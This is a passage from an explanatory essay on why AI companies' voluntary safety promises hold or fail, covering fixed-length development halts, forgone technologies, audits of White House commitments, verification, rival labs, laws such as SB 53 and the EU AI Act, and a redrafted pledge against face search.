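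OpenAI's August slowdown is different because its framework still had a threshold. The company suspected that Astra had reached it, slowed down, strengthened its protections and released the model less than four weeks after raising the concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the released model met the Critical threshold. This comes closest to a conditional promise working as intended, although the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI another urgent reason to act.

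These halts do not show that binding language is useless. Most of them followed alarming incidents, and the two companies paused at about the same time, which reduced what each stood to lose. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan suggests that they were competing to look attentive to safety. Most importantly, the fixed-length halts lasted weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be nearly half of a three-month lead. A company may willingly accept a pause that long and still refuse a halt with no end date, which the 2023 promise could have required.

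## What would make a lab's promise hold

Anthropic's 2023 promise to halt would hold only as long as the company wanted to keep it. A promise is most useful when that desire has weakened because of rivals, money or the appeal of a capability that has started to work. Some restraints have lasted for decades even though people stood to gain a great deal by dropping them, and these suggest what a stronger promise would need.

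### Technologies that people passed up

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares three such technologies: nuclear power, human challenge trials (vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers), and geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere). The estimates of their value come from a table AI Impacts compiled in 2023.

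| Technology | Estimated value passed up | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | National bans, and safety rules that raised American building costs about tenfold |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics review boards, backed by strong norms in medicine |

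These figures are rough. For the vaccine trials, the group's essay is more cautious than its table and mentions only "many thousands of lives".

In all three cases, the people who could say no were mostly regulators, review boards and scientists who would not have profited from saying yes, and the restraint did not depend on a company's promise. AI Impacts points out that the public blames a regulator who approves something harmful but rarely one who blocks something useful, which makes regulators cautious even when caution means giving up large benefits. Social norms strengthened the rules, since a drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence.

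Norms that aren't backed by rules can weaken quickly. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. However, opponents were still able to stop experiments.

AI Impacts' one serious doubt about its own cases is that nobody may have been very tempted. Society would have gained from faster vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them a month or two earlier. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they face a stronger temptation than most of the people in these studies did.

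### A clear scope

Governments found it easier to respect a ban on all poison gas than limits on bombing cities. Google's weapons pledge hardly applied once the company was selling general-purpose models.

A study of earlier promises to the US government gives some idea of how much vagueness matters. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each one if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

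The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The answers to individual questions varied even more.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share risk information with the government | 2 |
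| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help the public understand AI | 0 |

A missing point means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still have acted, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Some scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made neither. The companies might have done some of these things anyway, so the scores don't measure how much difference the promises made.

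Even so, the companies did best on promises that helped their business, such as describing what a model can do, which also advertises it.

Two researchers scored every company separately and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. If careful readers disagree that often about whether a company has kept a promise, a company accused of breaking one can usually find an interpretation under which it kept it. The researchers recommend promises that state a specific goal, apply to companies for which they make sense, and define what evidence would show that a company had met them.

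The drawback of a precise promise is that a company can build something just outside its definition. If it promises not to match faces, it can still try to identify people by the way they walk. All 30 questions in the study concern things companies should do, so the scores are only indirect evidence about promises not to build something.

### An early promise

Objectors have more influence before salaries and investments depend on a capability, as objectors to mirror bacteria did. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes a similar argument about governments that may one day want to restrain AI. He lists changes that would make this harder, and thinks governments could reverse the political influence of AI companies, but would find it difficult to reverse society's dependence on AI and almost impossible to reverse better training methods. Those methods reduce the computing power needed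 for a given ability every year, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

But it is also easy to make a promise early, before anyone knows what keeping it will require, as Anthropic did with its higher safety levels. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, after decades of work on them, and the promise held because the country could do without them. So a late promise can last if its maker knows and accepts what it requires, while an early one may fail once those requirements become clear.

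AI companies have missed the earliest opportunity to make promises about most capabilities. AI Impacts notes that many people have already invested their careers in AI, which makes a taboo like the one on geoengineering research harder to establish. A company can still make an early promise about a particular use that it doesn't yet sell.

### Who decides, and what a breach costs

A company that judges whether its own promise still applies has a financial interest in the answer. Giving the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the capability removes that interest, but it doesn't guarantee restraint. President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, and Britain's embryo research regulator recommended letting researchers grow embryos for longer, though neither stood to profit. Outside decision-makers can still be wrong or change their minds, but money is less likely to be the reason.

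The alternative is to make breaking the promise expensive. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what it gains by breaking the promise, *p* is the chance it gets caught, and *F* is what it loses if caught. If a forbidden product would earn $200 million and the company has an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

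California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover on makers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenues of $50 billion. Only the EU fine would deter a company of that size, and only if breaking its promise also broke the law.

The risk of losing the public's trust can also discourage a lab from breaking its promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise helps because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But they warn that the gains from breaking the promise may grow until they outweigh that damage, and that the government's intentions may change because new people take over or the same people come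 to want different things.

Their theory is about states, but both weaknesses apply to companies. A company's gain from breaking a promise grows as its models improve, and a new chief executive or new shareholders may not share the founders' objections. Google's history suggests a company can withstand the loss of reputation. It dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, and the following year the Pentagon gave it a classified contract.

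### Outside checks

Many of the promises in the previous sections concerned events that only the company could see. To address this, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay evaluators working inside an AI company. If they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If the company's funders pay them salaries that match the staff's, they are hardly independent. He quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, the non-profit that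 assessed it.

METR's assessment supports both sides. One of its staff concluded that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI research, which shows that an evaluator without legal powers was willing to report an awkward finding. But Anthropic's redactions meant the public had to take the conclusion largely on trust.

A promise not to train a dangerous model is also easier to verify than a promise to train it and keep it locked away. Barnett explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, whereas a few chips can run the finished model. Inspectors could plausibly find the training operation but not the few chips running the model, and a company could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips in a large data centre are doing, and AI Impacts warns that one training an AI may look much like one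 updating a search engine.

### Rivals under the same rule

If five labs each promise not to build a capability, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At least one lab would probably break its promise, even though each lab is fairly reliable.

| Chance that each lab keeps its promise | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|
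| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

For an 80% chance that all five hold, each would need to be almost 96% reliable.

Real labs are not independent, because clauses about rivals, like those in the safety frameworks, can let one lab's breach release all the others from their promises. Without such clauses, four of the five labs keep their promises on average. If one breach releases every lab and they all then break their promises, the average falls to about 1.6, because all five keep their promises 33% of the time and none do the rest of the time.

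The harm from one lab breaking its promise depends on the capability. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as worrying as one, so if four out of five companies refrain from building one, they prevent most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, all five would have to refrain.

A rule that binds every lab could make each one more likely to keep its promises, because a lab loses less by complying if it expects its rivals to comply too. But labs that negotiate such a rule privately may break antitrust law. The Associated Press reported that people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow AI development when they publicly supported a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could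 discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

The risk of an antitrust lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks, even though companies that publicly support the same idea have not obviously made an agreement. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid much of the difficulty because the companies would not have to make a deal with each other.

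It would still leave out companies in other countries. Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint requires governments to verify what their rivals are doing.

### Staff who can object

Employees are often the first to know that a company is breaking its word. They can also put pressure on the company, as Google's staff did in 2018 when they protested against its work on military drones. They have less power when management expects them to stay whatever happens, and AI may weaken them further if it does more of their work.

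On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

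Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to protect some secrets, and a researcher could mishandle them while doing useful work. But if staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, many will talk to evaluators less, even if OpenAI acted fairly. A workable promise would define in advance what employees may tell the evaluator. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it does not clearly protect those who go to a private evaluator.

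### What laws and proposals add

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and reports on frontier models. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework, which gives some legal force to what used to be voluntary. However, the company writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

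The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it lets the European Commission order them to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. The Act also bans a few practices, including building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, as Clearview did.

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new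 legal requirements. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Wheeler (2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*) objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed in December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments are more precise than those of 2023, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January.

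Amodei wants a law with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and not only at release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
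- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws. He also thinks people should still be able to sue a company that obeys the new rules if its carelessness causes harm, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals consistently favour Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require. That is a reason for legislators to write the details themselves, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad, and a company that says it can't stop alone ought to want them.

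Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in Congress in December 2026. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

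| | Legally binding? | Who checks from outside? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Nobody has to | Only the company |
| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission | European Commission, within the EU |
| White House Accord | No | An auditor the company hires | Only the company |
| Bills in Congress | If passed | Government regulator | Government regulator |
| Amodei's principles | If passed | Government or licensed testers; embedded evaluators | Government or licensed testers |

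Most of these measures regulate how companies build AI. Apart from the EU's short list of banned practices, they let a company decide which capabilities it will never build, so it would still have to write that promise itself.

### Rewriting one promise

Suppose Carla persuades her company to promise, "We will not build face search." An outsider could not tell whether the company had broken this. It might already have a prototype, buy a firm that sells the tool, or insist that a chatbot which happens to recognise strangers is not a search engine. A better version might read:

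1. Until the end of 2031, the company and every firm it controls will not develop, use, sell or publish a system that identifies people from pictures of their faces, unless those people have signed up for it.
2. The company may still let people unlock a phone with their own face, or group a user's photographs without naming anyone.
3. Twice a year, an auditor whom the company cannot dismiss will test every system that can read images on photographs of 1,000 volunteers. The volunteers will not be public figures and will not have signed up. If a system identifies more than five of them, the company has broken its promise.
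4. The auditor may inspect projects and stored face data, speak to any employee in confidence, and publish its findings.
5. For each breach, the company will pay 5% of its annual revenue to a named charity, which can sue for the money.
6. The company can end or weaken the promise early only with a year's public notice and the consent of a panel whose members own no shares in it.

The allowance of five covers lucky guesses and clues such as a name badge. A system that could identify one stranger in 100 would identify ten of the volunteers on average and would fail the test about 93% of the time. Anything close to a useful product would almost certainly fail.

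| Condition | How the new version does |
|---|---|
| Precise scope | Good, though identifying people by their walk would escape it |
| Made early | Partly; the company has a prototype but no customers |
| Independent decision-maker | Good, if the company does not choose the panel |
| Cost of a breach | 5% of revenue may be less than the product would earn |
| Outside verification | Good for products, weaker for a hidden prototype |
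| Rivals bound | No |
| Staff able to object | Good, as long as the company honours their confidence |

The fourth clause matters because an auditor can only test systems they know about. A hidden prototype needs staff and a database of faces, and either could reveal it. The sixth clause prevents the company from changing the promise on the day it announces the change, as Anthropic did with its policy. No wording can bind rivals, so people may still be able to identify strangers with another company's tool.

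### The case against binding promises

The companies most willing to sign a strict promise are probably those that least need one. Clearview, for example, would not have signed this promise. A binding promise may therefore leave the market to careless companies, which is the replaceability argument. This objection is weaker when only a few companies can build the capability, because each refusal removes a large part of the supply. The objection also supports passing a law, which would bind companies that would not sign.

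A promise may also forbid something that turns out to be good. If the biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had made the pause permanent, they would have given up decades of medical research. AI Impacts considers the public's support for the current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", and the delay to vaccine trials may have led to many deaths. The independent decision-makers who make restraint last can also prolong it when it is mistaken. Face search might one day help find missing children, but a company that had promised never to build it would have to refuse.

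An end date and a way to amend the promise reduce this danger, but each gives the company a way out. One compromise is to specify at the start what would justify a change. Carla's company could promise to reconsider if a public body showed that face search would find missing children whom other methods could not, and that the tool could be limited to that purpose. It could also rule out reasons such as a better prototype, a competitor's launch or a large order.
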